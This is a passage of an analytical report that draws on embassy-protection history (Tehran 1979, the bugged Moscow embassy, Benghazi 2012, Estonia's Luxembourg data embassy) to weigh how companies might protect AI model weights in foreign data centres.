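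Reciprocity did not protect the embassy either, although it seems to have helped Iraq. According to the CIA paper, the groups in two Iraqi consulates left after Iraq had seized Iranian consulates in return and Khomeini had called a halt. The United States had less leverage of this kind because the militants wanted it to break off diplomatic relations. Daugherty reports that they had planned to hold the staff until it did.

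### What a host may do about suspected spies

Khomeini defended the seizure by calling the embassy a centre of espionage. There was some truth in this, since Ahern's station was meeting secret informants, and one of its tasks was to restore American monitoring of Soviet missile tests from northern Iran. But Iran gave the Court no evidence of spying, and the judges held that even proof would not have justified Iran's conduct, because diplomatic law provides other remedies.

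Article 9 of the Convention lets a host declare any diplomat *persona non grata* (unwelcome) at any time without giving a reason. The sending state must then recall that person or end their work at the mission. If it does not, the host may stop recognising them as a member of the mission, and they soon lose their immunity. If diplomats seriously abuse their position, the host can break off relations and close the whole mission. Police may also briefly arrest a diplomat they catch committing an assault or similar offence, to prevent the crime. Before the seizure, Iran had neither expelled an American diplomat nor broken off relations.

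These remedies make inviolability easier for a host to accept. The host is not allowed to search the embassy, but it can make the occupants leave without proving anything. No such rule applies to a private data centre, so a host that suspected spying there would probably use its ordinary powers of search and seizure, which the owner fears most. An agreement could instead let the host order the site to shut down and the foreign staff to leave, once the owner had erased the weights. A host might object that this would also give the owner time to erase evidence of spying.

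### What the judgment achieved

The United States won on almost every point. The International Court of Justice held, by 13 votes to 2, that Iran had violated its obligations and was still violating them. It unanimously ordered Iran to release the hostages at once and to hand the embassy and its archives to a protecting power, a third state that would look after American interests. It also held, by 12 votes to 3, that Iran owed reparation, but left the amount to be decided later.

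On 15 December 1979 the International Court of Justice issued a provisional order for Iran to return the embassy and free the hostages. Iran's foreign minister publicly rejected it the next day. Iran continued to hold hostages after the Court's judgment of 24 May 1980 and released the last of them on 20 January 1981, nearly eight months later. The CIA's *444 Days in Tehran* records that they had been held for 444 days.

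In April 1980, President Carter called off an American military rescue after equipment broke down inside Iran, and two aircraft then collided during the withdrawal. Eight servicemen died, according to ADST, an oral-history organisation for US diplomats. The judges, who were preparing their decision at the time, criticised the operation as likely to undermine respect for the judicial process, but they did not rule on whether it was legal.

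The CIA paper attributes the end of the crisis to economic sanctions, international isolation and diplomatic pressure from intermediaries. These worked only as the hostages became less useful to Iran's politicians. The judgment may have deepened Iran's isolation, but its effect is hard to separate from those of two Security Council resolutions and the American freeze on Iranian assets.

The order to return the archives could not make them secret again. The volumes kept appearing for years, and anyone can still read them in the Internet Archive's *Documents from the US Espionage Den, Iran Embassy* (2015).

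A more strongly worded treaty would hardly have helped on 4 November, since the Iranian authorities knew what the existing one required. The embassy's safety depended on whether someone in Tehran with enough authority sent help that morning. The Americans controlled how many secrets they kept in the building and how early they began to destroy them. A company with model weights in a foreign data centre has the same two choices, and it should make them on the assumption that the host's police may not come.

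## Moscow, 1980s: a host state that bugged the new US embassy building

The KGB, the host government's own security service, planted listening devices throughout a new US embassy office building in Moscow while Soviet contractors were putting it up. Construction began in 1979, but American diplomats could not move in until 2000.

### What the Americans agreed to

According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1969 to exchange embassy sites in their capitals on free 85-year leases, and in December 1972 they settled the conditions of construction. The host country's contractor would lay the foundations and build the structure with its own materials. The country whose embassy it was could choose the materials for everything else, but had to use host-country workers except to finish the interior of the top four floors. Both countries were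 to move into their buildings at the same time.

Henry Hyde, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, investigated why Washington had accepted these terms. In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Hyde (1990) found three reasons in State Department documents. First, if Americans built in Moscow, Soviet workers could build in Washington, where they might spy. Second, Soviet labour might be cheaper, and Soviet firms had built all the other foreign embassies in Moscow. Third, US intelligence agencies were confident that they could find and disable any bugs.

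The United States then gave up much of its leverage by letting the Soviets start building in Washington in March 1977, more than two years before its own work began in Moscow. By 1979 Soviet diplomats were moving into their new housing.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared how the two countries ran their building sites:

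| | Soviet site in Washington | American site in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | The Soviets allowed only concrete poured on site | Soviet firms made precast parts elsewhere, with no American supervision |
| Supervision | About 30 Soviet staff watched 100 American workers | 20–30 Navy Seabees (construction troops) watched 600–800 Soviet workers |
| Materials | The Soviets inspected everything before use and often stopped work over doubts | The Americans inspected less strictly and did not want to slow construction |
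| Plans | Drawings said little more than "office area" | Drawings named almost every office, which showed the KGB where to listen |

The precast parts gave the KGB its best opportunity because it could work on them in a factory that no American supervised. The Americans installed perimeter sensors and cameras at the site, but a series of "mishaps" soon disabled them.

### Warnings and discovery

Victor Sheymov, a KGB defector, warned American officials in 1980 that the KGB planned to hide devices in the concrete and steel beams. He said it would also tunnel to the foundations and later put more devices in furniture and equipment. He urged them to stop construction. US intelligence had independent confirmation in 1982, but work continued for three more years. Hyde attributes the delay partly to the State Department's wish to avoid a diplomatic quarrel and partly to the intelligence agencies'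 belief that they could remove the bugs.

On 17 August 1985 the State Department locked the Soviet workers out without warning. The department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011) reports that someone had altered the reinforcing bars in the concrete pillars to serve as antennae. Officials had also found unauthorised changes to the roof design and caught workers putting objects into the concrete.

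American technicians then searched the unfinished building around the clock. They worked in silence in case some devices were active, and often in the cold and dark. They found many devices but could not establish that they had found them all. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who led one of the official reviews, reported in 1987 that the United States did not yet understand the technology or the strategy behind it. Hyde (1990) suggested in *Embassy Moscow* that the KGB might have wanted the Americans to find a few devices so that they would stop looking. Engineers also worried that continuing the search would weaken the structure, because it meant removing more pieces.

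### Making the building usable

In 1987 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended demolishing the office building. The United States had spent about $23 million of a planned $65 million on it. President Reagan agreed in October 1988, but Congress could not agree on a plan. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) reports that the State Department estimated the cost of demolition and rebuilding at $270 million, most of it for security.

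The Americans also needed the host state's agreement to rebuild, and they got it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador what he described as the plans for the bugging, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*. Washington had no sure way to check that the plans were complete. In June 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans control the design and finish the building with American materials.

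Congress chose a partial rebuild and provided $240 million. Starting in January 1997, American contractors with top-secret clearance took the eight-storey building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. Senior diplomats would work on the new floors. The Seattle Times' *Behind The Veil, New U.S. Embassy Rises In Moscow* (1997) calls the six floors below the "dirty" floors, meant for clerical and other less sensitive work. The State Department cleared the building for use from 5 May 2000.

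The Seattle Times put the total cost at $376 million, including money spent before the 1985 halt. That figure probably covers more than the offices. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) found that by March 1987 the State Department had spent about $137 million on the embassy project, which also included housing and recreational buildings.

### The Marine who helped the KGB

Sergeant Clayton Lonetree was a Marine Security Guard at the old Moscow embassy, which the Americans were still using. He became involved with Violetta Seina, a Soviet employee of the embassy, and through her met a KGB officer who called himself "Uncle Sasha". Lonetree continued to help the KGB after the Marines moved him to Vienna, where he confessed in December 1986.

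A court-martial convicted Lonetree in August 1987 and sentenced him to 30 years, which a general cut to 25. According to the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review's *United States v. Lonetree*, he had identified covert American intelligence agents to the Soviets and given them floor plans and office assignments for the embassies in Moscow and Vienna. ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022) reports that after further reductions he served nine years and left prison in 1996.

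The first allegations were much worse. In March 1987 another guard, Corporal Arnold Bracy, confessed to helping Lonetree let Soviet agents into the embassy's most sensitive areas, partly by turning off alarms. Under the worst-case assessment, the agents had visited repeatedly for hours at a time, so the Americans had to presume that the KGB had every document and had compromised all the communications equipment.

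The evidence for those visits soon weakened. Bracy withdrew his confession, although he had failed two lie-detector tests, and no court convicted him of espionage. In May 1987, *Marine Ex-Guard at Embassy To Be Tried for Espionage* (Moore, 1987) reported that the Marines had dropped the charges that Lonetree let Soviet agents in. According to the U.S. State Department history, the two men stood night watch together only twice, both times before Lonetree began working with the KGB officer. Lonetree denied working with Bracy and passed lie-detector tests about this.

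Jack Matlock, a later ambassador to Moscow, argued that Washington had also blamed the embassy for losses that began elsewhere. AFSA's *Communications Behind Iron Curtain* quotes him attributing the exposure of American informants in the Soviet Union to two moles, Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI. His account suggests that Lonetree contributed less to the damage than officials feared, though it does not clear him of what he did.

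The response was still disruptive and expensive. The embassy sent no classified messages from March 1987 until April 1988. It shipped 120 crates of communications equipment to Washington for inspection, and the Marine Corps replaced the whole guard detachment. Time's *Fallout from the Scandal* reports that the State Department replaced five communications centres in four cities at $5 million each. An AI company that suspected a technician of copying its weights would face the same uncertainty, but it could not make a stolen model secret again, whereas an embassy can change its codes and equipment.

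### The rules that followed

Congress and the State Department tried to prevent a repeat of the Moscow embassy bugging by controlling who built embassies and what went into them. In 1986 Congress gave the Secretary of State 90 days to issue stricter security rules for contractors on diplomatic buildings and to restrict their access to blueprints (now *22 U.S.C. § 4853*). A 1987 law added a construction security certification, which the Moscow building needed before anyone could move in.

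The Bureau of Diplomatic Security began assigning a security team to each construction project, including Seabees who watched the workers and checked for tampering. The department's buildings office resisted because it feared delays and higher costs. In December 1989, the buildings office took over the programme.

Materials shipped to the embassy needed protection too. The Foreign Service Journal (2024) describes how the KGB bugged 16 typewriters at US missions, 13 in Moscow and three in Leningrad, over six years before the Americans understood the attack in 1984. The typewriters had probably travelled to the Soviet Union without an escort. From 1987, the State Department required secure transport for all materials, including furniture, used in new construction and security upgrades abroad.

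The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also wanted American workers to replace local staff at missions in high-risk countries. The Moscow embassy had employed more than 200 Soviet citizens, many of them known to work for the KGB. Arthur Hartman, the ambassador until 1987, opposed removing them. According to Hyde, he argued that American support staff could also be recruited, and that known KGB workers were safer than Americans of uncertain loyalty. The Lonetree case gave both sides some support, because the spy was an American whom a Soviet employee had helped recruit.

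In 1986, during a round of diplomatic expulsions, the Soviet government withdrew all its citizens from the embassy's staff. For a while diplomats cleaned their own toilets. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy Hiring Russians* reports that the embassy then relied on 136 American contract workers, who needed security clearances, apartments and a paid trip home each year. The embassy later began hiring Russians again.

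The committee recommended that Marine guards serve no more than six to nine months in such countries, have earlier experience at other posts, and take a lie-detector test at the end of each tour. It was also troubled that the alarms depended on a single Marine at the main guard post, which meant the KGB needed to recruit very few people.

### Why Article 22 gave little help

Article 22's ban on entry did not cover the factory that made the concrete parts. It may not have covered an unfinished office block either, because the Convention defines mission premises by their use. Washington had signed an agreement allowing the Soviet workers on the site. Soviet agents did not need to enter the building once the devices were in its walls.

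Bugging an embassy is hard to reconcile with the host's duty to protect it from intrusion or with the Convention's rule on free communication. But the Americans had to find the devices before they could complain, and the Soviet government, which was responsible for protecting the embassy, had planted them. In 1988 the United States claimed $29 million from the Soviet Union for poor workmanship and delays, and was still considering whether to claim for the bugging as well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bills Soviets for $29 Million on Embassy Building*.

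The United States could respond more strongly through reciprocity, because the Soviets were also building a new embassy in Washington. They finished it in 1985, but the United States did not let them, or the Russians after them, occupy it until 1994. A company with a bugged data centre would need its own government to find something else the host wanted and withhold it.

The consent rule is still useful once a building is occupied. When a serious fire broke out at the old embassy in 1988, Soviet "firefighters" arrived remarkably fast. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports that they were eager to reach the upper floors and roof, which held some of the most sensitive equipment. The embassy could legally refuse them entry, a right the manager of a private data centre probably would not have.

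### A data centre built by the host's contractors

A data centre could depend on its host much as the Moscow embassy did, with host contractors putting up the building, the host supplying power and network connections, and local technicians repairing the machines. But microphones in the concrete would pick up little useful information in a hall full of servers, so a hostile intelligence service would do better to tamper with the servers or network equipment, or to recruit someone who handles them.

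The company would have some advantages over the embassy. Soviet firms made the embassy's beams, but few host countries make advanced AI chips, so the company could control its servers until they reached the border. It could also remove a suspect server much more easily than the Americans could remove a beam.

Several of the Moscow remedies would work at a data centre. The company could escort its servers from the factory and store them under guard. It could keep the host's builders from learning which rooms would hold the most valuable equipment, and have its own vetted staff fit out those rooms after the builders left. Requiring two people for any sensitive task would address the committee's worry about the lone Marine. The company should secure these terms before it starts building, because the United States did not get them in Moscow until 1992.

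Building a whole AI campus with cleared American workers and American materials is much less realistic. Adding four floors in Moscow and refitting the rest took more than three years, long enough for many AI chips to become well out of date. Cleared workers were also scarce. When the State Department tried to bring in Americans after the 1985 lockout, 19 of the 42 contractors it hired lacked the necessary security clearances.

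Secure shipping would also be difficult on that scale. The State Department sent some building materials as diplomatic pouches, which the host may not open. One official admitted that this stretched the intent of the Vienna Convention. By 1985, 40 countries had restricted incoming pouches. A private company has no diplomatic pouch, so the host's customs officers could open its crates.

A company also couldn't easily copy the division between clean and dirty floors. It could keep its encryption keys in a small, closely guarded room. But the chips running a model need its weights in usable form, so for a large model the sensitive area may cover much of the hall.

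Hardware checks can make up for some of this. Technicians can compare a server's circuit boards with a trusted sample, and many chips can produce a signed record of the software they loaded at startup. These checks could catch tampering in transit and reduce the need to watch every crate. They are weaker against methods inspectors do not know about. The Moscow typewriters were in daily use for years before anyone understood how the KGB had altered them. Hyde conceded that even after the most elaborate precautions, nobody could swear that a new embassy was free of bugs.

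The checks also cannot detect a technician with legitimate access who is working for the host. Lonetree handed over floor plans and names without tampering with any equipment. A company would still need to vet its staff, limit each person's access, and keep its most valuable weights out of any country whose intelligence service it could not expect to resist.

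## Benghazi, 2012: a host state too weak to protect the US mission

On the night of 11 September 2012, armed men overran the US mission in Benghazi, the largest city in eastern Libya. Four Americans died, including the ambassador, Chris Stevens. Libya's new government had come to power with American support, but it barely controlled Benghazi, where militias did most of the policing.

The main official account comes from the Accountability Review Board for Benghazi, a panel the Secretary of State convened under a law on serious attacks against US missions. The board published its findings in December 2012, and several congressional committees then investigated the attack themselves.

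### A temporary post

Stevens first came to Benghazi in April 2011 as envoy to the rebels fighting Muammar Qaddafi. After the rebels took Tripoli, the capital, they moved their government there, and Stevens left Benghazi in November. The State Department kept the compound open and in December extended its operation for one year. It never made the compound a consulate or formally notified the Libyan government of it.

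The State Department classed the compound as a temporary residence, although staff also used it as a full-time office. This exempted it from the security standards for offices and made it ineligible for the main fund for building upgrades. Diplomatic Security found other money to raise the outer wall, install vehicle barriers and put a steel gate on a "safe area" inside the main villa. The perimeter was still long and weak, and the interior fence was incomplete, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Facilities in Benghazi, Libya* (2014). An outgoing security officer warned his successor that headquarters was reluctant to spend much on a post that might close in a few months.

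### Who guarded the compound

Five Diplomatic Security agents were at the post on the night of the attack, but two of them had come from Tripoli with Stevens. The post had repeatedly asked for five agents of its own, but between 1 January and 9 September it had five on only 23 days. Washington filled the positions with volunteers on short assignments. None of the agents stationed in Benghazi that September had served at a high-threat post before, according to the House Select Committee on Benghazi's *Final Report* (2016).

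Blue Mountain, a British security company, supplied five Libyan guards per shift to work the gates, patrol and raise the alarm. They were unarmed because Libyan political sensitivities ruled out armed private guards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The camera monitor in their booth was broken, and new cameras were still in boxes because no technician had come to install them.

The only armed Libyans living on the compound came from the February 17 Martyrs' Brigade, a coalition of militias with loose ties to the government. The brigade substituted for the protection that Libya owed the mission under the Vienna Convention, but the government did not control it. The Americans paid each man $28 a day and reportedly expected him to bring his own weapon. Four brigade members normally lived near the front gate, but one had been away for days. The brigade had responded well to small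 bomb attacks in April and June. By September, however, it had stopped escorting the mission's vehicles in a dispute over pay and hours.

There were no Marines. The Congressional Research Service notes that this was not unusual for a small post that produced no classified information.

### The attack

The mission had asked for a marked police car outside the compound at all hours, and had asked again for one to cover Stevens's visit. One arrived at 21:02 and left at 21:42. A Libyan security official later told the local press that he had withdrawn it "to prevent civilian casualties".

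Dozens of armed men came through the main gate at about the time the car left. The contract guards and militiamen fled further into the compound. An agent watching the security cameras sounded the alarm and called the embassy in Tripoli and the Annex, a CIA base about two kilometres away.

Another agent took Stevens and Sean Smith, a communications officer, into the villa's safe area. The other three agents ran to other buildings for their rifles and body armour. Two of them tried to return to the villa but found armed men blocking the way and barricaded themselves in. None of the five agents fired a shot, and the Accountability Review Board for Benghazi judged this a sound decision because the attackers had far more people and weapons.

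The attackers burned the militia's quarters, apparently with fuel cans they found beside new generators. They entered the villa and banged on the safe area's gate but did not get through it, then set the building on fire. The agent with Stevens and Smith crawled through thick smoke to an escape window and climbed out, then found that they had not followed him. He went back in several times but could not find them. The compound had no breathing apparatus, and both men died of smoke inhalation.

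A CIA team of six security officers and an interpreter spent about 20 minutes trying to get help and heavy weapons from friendly militias, then left the Annex just after 22:00. Near the compound they asked February 17 fighters to cover their advance. The fighters refused, saying they would rather negotiate with the attackers, though a few eventually joined the team. The Americans recovered Smith's body but could not find Stevens, and they withdrew to the Annex by about 23:30. Libyans later found Stevens in the villa and took him to hospital, where doctors could not revive him.

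Gunmen began firing on the Annex just before midnight and continued for about an hour. At about 05:15, mortar shells hit a roof there and killed two security officers, Tyrone Woods and Glen Doherty. A Libyan militia with ties to the government escorted the survivors to the airport at about 06:30.

The Senate committee and the review board recorded when each outside force arrived:

| Force | Starting point | Arrival |
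|---|---|---|
| CIA security team | Annex, about 2 km away | Near the compound at about 22:10 |
| More February 17 militiamen | Barracks less than 2 km away | At the villa nearly an hour after the attack began |
| Seven-person embassy team | Tripoli | Benghazi airport at about 01:15, the Annex at about 05:00 |
| US special operations force | Croatia | A base in Italy at 19:57 on 12 September |
| US Marine platoon | Spain | Tripoli at 20:56 on 12 September |

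The embassy team spent more than three hours at the airport, partly because it had to negotiate with militias for vehicles and an escort. Libya's weakness therefore delayed the American reinforcements as well as the Libyan ones.

The CIA had protected its own site, the Annex, better. After an attack on the British ambassador's convoy in June, it reviewed the Annex's security and quickly improved it, and by September it had nine security officers there. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2014) interviewed eight of the security staff who were in Benghazi that night. According to GBH's *House Panel Finds No Intelligence Failure Before Benghazi Attack* (2014), the committee found the CIA's security sufficient but concluded that the State Department's compound "was not well-protected". The Annex's defenders drove off the gunmen who attacked around midnight. But guards and gates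 could not stop the later mortar attack, and the base chief told the Senate committee that he decided to evacuate after it.

### Where the inquiries disagree

The official accounts differ on how the attackers entered the compound and who was guarding it. The review board could not establish how they got through the gate, but suspected that fleeing guards had left the pedestrian entrance open. The Senate committee states that attackers climbed the vehicle gate and opened it. The committee also counts three Libyan police officers among the guards, while the board omits them from its description of the security force.

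Some members of the CIA team were frustrated that they had not left the Annex sooner. The board concluded that the team leader decided for himself when to go, but the CIA base chief told the Senate committee that he had sent the team. Neither inquiry found that anyone had deliberately held the team back.

Responsibility for the weak security is harder to settle. The board mainly blamed senior managers in two State Department bureaus, but also found that the embassy in Tripoli had not pressed strongly enough for more protection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that Stevens asked Washington in July for at least 13 temporary security staff for Libya, and that the department never met the request. In August the department let the assignment of a 16-member military security team in Tripoli expire, although the team had cost it nothing. The general in charge of US forces in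 Africa then twice offered to keep the team there, and Stevens declined both times.

The inquiries agree that US intelligence had no specific warning of the attack, but the Senate committee found "ample strategic warning", including hundreds of reports on the danger to Western facilities in Libya. Siegel (2016) reported in *Benghazi Committee Report* that the House select committee spent two years and $7 million on its investigation without challenging the earlier inquiries' main conclusions.

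### What a weak host owes

The special duty under Article 22 is a duty to try to protect the mission, so the "appropriate steps" depend on what the host knows and what forces it has. Unlike Iran in 1979, Libya could have argued that it had no warning and no reliable force to send.

The review board called the Libyan response "profoundly lacking" and attributed it to weak capacity and the near absence of central government control in Benghazi. But the government helped the embassy's charter plane get to Benghazi, arranged militia support for the evacuation and lent a military aircraft to fly out the last Americans and the dead.

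But Libya's weakness would not excuse every failure. It could evidently provide a police car, since one had stood at the gate for 40 minutes. A single car would probably not have stopped the attack, but withdrawing it is hard to describe as an appropriate step.

The compound's legal status could have given Libya another defence. Article 12 required Libya's express consent for an office outside Tripoli, and the United States had not even formally notified Libya of the compound. Libya would still have had to protect Stevens himself, because Article 29 requires a host to take all appropriate steps to prevent attacks on a diplomat's person.

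The same treaty duty therefore provides less protection in a weak state. If the host did all it could, the sending state may have no legal claim even after losing its people and its building.

### What changed afterwards

The State Department asked for 35 new Marine detachments and renegotiated its agreement with the Marine Corps. The Marines' main task had been to protect classified information and equipment, and the new terms made protecting people a primary mission too.

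The department appointed a senior official to oversee high-threat posts. Before opening or reopening one, it must now set up a team from several bureaus to settle security questions and make sure the post gets the resources it needs. Congress has also let the department weigh quality against price when it chooses guard contractors, instead of taking the lowest acceptable bid. Better contractors would not have solved the problem in Benghazi, though, because Libya did not accept armed private guards.

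Washington also showed it was willing to close posts. In August 2013 it shut 19 embassies and consulates for several days after receiving intelligence about a possible attack. Reportedly, only four were on the high-threat list.

Later reviews found the reforms incomplete. In September 2013 the department's inspector general reported that no single office weighed the danger at a post against the value of staying there. According to the Congressional Research Service, the inspector general also doubted that the department was following the review board's intent on minimum standards for temporary buildings. A panel of outside experts found that waivers of security standards had become common.

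Money and time were also obstacles. In July 2013 the acting head of Diplomatic Security testified that about 110 posts needed more secure buildings. Fifteen high-threat posts lacked facilities that met standards dating from the 1980s.

### Measuring a host before building there

Americans generally considered Benghazi fairly safe in 2011, but security there deteriorated within months. A company that avoids cities run by militias could therefore still end up with a data centre in one. Because a data centre is meant to operate for many years, its owner should assess the host's capacity to protect it before choosing a site and regularly afterwards.

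The number of police nearby is a poor measure of how quickly help will arrive. The February 17 militia had barracks less than two kilometres from the compound, yet its reinforcements took nearly an hour. The company should find out which forces the government actually commands and who can order them out at night, then time them in drills. It can compare their response time with how long its own guards and doors could delay an attacker. If the doors hold for 15 minutes and the police need 40, the company has to make up the difference or build elsewhere.

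The safe area in Benghazi kept out the attackers but not the smoke. Fire deserves particular attention at data centres because they usually store large amounts of diesel for their backup generators.

The company also needs to decide in advance what would make it leave. The mission in Benghazi had "tripwires", events that were supposed to prompt a reduction in staff or a suspension of work. State Department officials knew several of these had occurred and discussed suspending operations, but never did. Britain closed its Benghazi office in June and the Red Cross left in August, though France, Italy and others stayed. The Accountability Review Board for Benghazi thought people who live with violence for long enough come to treat it as normal.

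Stevens also had reasons to stay. He wanted to turn the mission into a permanent consulate, and the House Select Committee on Benghazi quotes his deputy's 2013 testimony that the money for it would lapse unless Washington approved a plan by 30 September 2012. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a site would find it even harder to leave, so its tripwires should require specific actions. For example, an armed attack on another foreign company in the city could oblige it to remove its most valuable weights the same day.

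A diplomatic mission can fly out its people and carry or destroy its papers. The Americans abandoned both Benghazi sites within about nine hours of the first shots. A company could evacuate its staff and erase its model weights faster than that, but it could not move the building or its power equipment, and removing thousands of servers would take too long in an emergency. It should therefore put no more hardware in a weak state than it can afford to lose.

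## Estonia's government servers in Luxembourg: embassy-like protection by treaty

Estonia keeps copies of essential government data on its own servers in Luxembourg, at a site usually called a "data embassy". Luxembourg's police normally need Estonia's permission to enter the server room. This protection resembles an embassy's but comes from a separate treaty, which the two prime ministers signed on 20 June 2017.

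### Why Estonia needed a new treaty

Estonia has no paper version of its laws, land registry or other key records, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. If it lost the digital versions, it might not be able to establish who owns a piece of land. Cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites (Nighat, *Data embassies*, 2026), and the country also has to plan for a Russian invasion. With copies of its records abroad, a government in exile could in principle keep some public services running.

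Euronews (2019) quotes the director of Luxembourg's government IT centre as saying that storing the copy in a public cloud would not have given Estonia the same guarantees about protecting its data and knowing where it was.

The Vienna Convention did not clearly offer those guarantees either. It protects buildings used for the purposes of a diplomatic mission, such as representation and negotiation, and a server room that backs up the land registry is not used for either. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Estonia’s Digital Embassies and the Concept of Sovereignty* (2019) states that the site has no diplomatic purpose.

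The Convention's rule on archives has a similar gap. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) reports that Denza reads the rule as covering a mission's files in cyberspace and on computers outside the host state. That reading helps an embassy that stores its email on a distant server, but it does not cover a national population register, which is not one of the embassy's files.

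A lawyer could argue the opposite, since the Convention's list of diplomatic functions is open-ended. *The Estonian Data Embassy and the Applicability of the Vienna Convention* (Robinson, Kask and Krimmer, 2019) explored whether the Convention could apply. Kask had been the chief legal officer in the Estonian government's IT office, so someone close to the project still thought the question worth examining after the treaty was signed.

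The two governments avoided the argument by writing their own rules. The preamble to their agreement places it "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention but calls the Convention "not sufficient" for hosting data. In the memorandum attached to its approval bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), Luxembourg's government wrote that the centre is not an embassy in law or in diplomacy and that the Convention does not apply to it, although the Convention inspired most of its privileges.

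OECD OPSI, which collects examples of government innovation, carries a description that calls the project an agreement to "expand" the Convention. The word "expand" is misleading, because two countries cannot change what the Convention requires of its other parties.

### The mansion in Paris

Estonia could also have tried simply declaring the server room part of an embassy. The International Court of Justice's *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings (Equatorial Guinea v. France)* (2020) later showed that such a declaration achieves little if the host objects.

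The case concerned a building at 42 avenue Foch in Paris. French investigators suspected that Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, had bought it with misappropriated public money. On 28 September and 3 October 2011, they seized his luxury cars there and in nearby car parks. On 4 October, Equatorial Guinea's embassy told France that it had used the building for diplomatic functions for years, and somebody put up paper signs reading "Embassy premises". France rejected the claim a week later.

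French investigators searched the building again in February 2012, and in July a judge ordered it attached, which kept it available for confiscation. Eight days later, the embassy announced that its offices were now in the building.

The Court held that a state cannot impose its choice of embassy building on a host that objects. Under the Convention, states establish diplomatic missions by mutual consent. A host can also expel an unwelcome diplomat, but has no equivalent remedy for an unwelcome building. If the sending state could choose alone, the host would have to protect the building against its will or break off diplomatic relations, and it would have to keep protecting the premises even after a break.

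The host may object only if it does so in good time and its objection is not arbitrary and does not discriminate between states. France met all three conditions. It answered within a week, it had no sign that the building was in diplomatic use, and accepting the claim might have obstructed a criminal investigation. Equatorial Guinea also had another embassy building in Paris, which France recognised.

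The judges decided nine to seven that the mansion had never become mission premises. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* objects that the majority's rule could deny protection to a building despite clear evidence of diplomatic work inside. The Convention defines premises by their use, so Robinson's reading is closer to its definition, but the majority's is easier to reconcile with the burden that Article 22 places on a host state.

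The United States therefore could not protect an American data centre by calling it an embassy annex after the local police had begun an investigation. The label might not be enough even if the host raised no objection. France had argued that a building must also actually be used for the mission, and the Court did not need to decide whether that was right.

Equatorial Guinea did win a court order in December 2016 that required France to treat the building as inviolable until the case was over, which kept France from confiscating it for four years. The United States could not count on a similar order, because it has left the protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction.

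### What Luxembourg and Estonia agreed

The 2017 agreement has only ten articles. Article 1 defines the premises as a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides for Estonian data, systems and equipment. Estonia owns the equipment.

Under Article 2, Luxembourg supplies the room in full working order and gives Estonia's authorised representative access. Estonia pays rent, which the agreement leaves to a separate arrangement between Luxembourg's government IT centre and Estonia's economy ministry.

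**Entry.** Article 3 of the agreement makes the premises inviolable and exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Luxembourg officials may not enter without approval from Estonia's representative, but the agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety. Embassies have no such exception. One would have let the Soviet "firefighters" into the old American embassy in Moscow. The exception makes more sense for a server room, which may be empty when a fire starts and may share a building with other people's machines.

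Article 4 of the treaty requires Luxembourg to take "all appropriate measures" against intrusion or damage. This is almost the wording of Article 22 of the Vienna Convention, but Article 4 adds that the measures must match the protection Luxembourg itself receives. A court could therefore compare the guards, locks and alarms at the Estonian room with those at Luxembourg's own facilities. The Vienna Convention provides no such comparison for an ordinary embassy.

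The standard works because Luxembourg protects its own facilities well. A government that could not secure its own ministries could meet it while providing very little protection.

Article 5 of the treaty gives Estonia's equipment and software licences immunity from "every form of legal process", so a creditor could not ask a Luxembourg court to seize a server. Article 6 classes everything Estonia stores in the room as its state archives and makes them inviolable. This closes the gap in the Vienna Convention because nobody has to show that a file belongs to a diplomatic mission.

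Article 6 also gives the centre's communications the same treatment as a diplomatic mission's. Estonia may use any code or encryption and may send material by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the centre's communications. If an event outside both countries' control interrupts them, the centre gets the same priority as a mission.

Article 7 bars Estonia from using the premises in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose, but Luxembourg has no right to inspect the servers to check.

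Under Article 8, international and European Union law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law fills gaps where it applies. If the two countries can't settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators make a final and binding decision. Each country appoints one, and those two choose the third. If the appointments are not complete within three months, either country can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them, so neither can block a case by refusing to take part.

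Either country can terminate the agreement alone with 24 months' notice under Article 10, although Article 9 requires both to consent to any amendment. After termination, Luxembourg must return the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect the data and equipment as it would its own archives until it can hand them to a legal representative of Estonia. These rules would matter if Russia occupied Estonia and installed a government that asked for the servers.

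The agreement gives individuals no privileges or immunities, so the Luxembourg police could arrest an Estonian technician outside the server room, although they could not follow the technician inside.

### Who guards the servers

Luxembourg is responsible for the building's physical security. According to its government's memorandum, the building and rooms meet NATO's physical security standards, although the agreement does not mention NATO. Neither document names a guard force. The agreement does not provide for Estonian guards, so there is no equivalent of the Marines who guard American embassies.

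e-Estonia's *data embassy*, on the Estonian government's promotional site, describes the centre as having "Tier 4" security, the highest level. That is less informative about guards than it sounds, because data centre tiers mainly measure whether a site keeps running when power or cooling equipment fails.

Secrecy and restricted access provide some of the protection. ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg* reports that the servers' location is secret and only people with clearance can reach them. Estonia controls access through its authorised representative.

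Estonia is responsible for protecting the data from anyone who gets into the premises. The agreement allows it to encrypt its communications, and it uses KSI Blockchain, which records digital fingerprints of files. If someone alters a file, its fingerprint no longer matches the recorded one, which reveals the tampering. This does not stop anyone from reading or copying the file, so Estonia also needs encryption.

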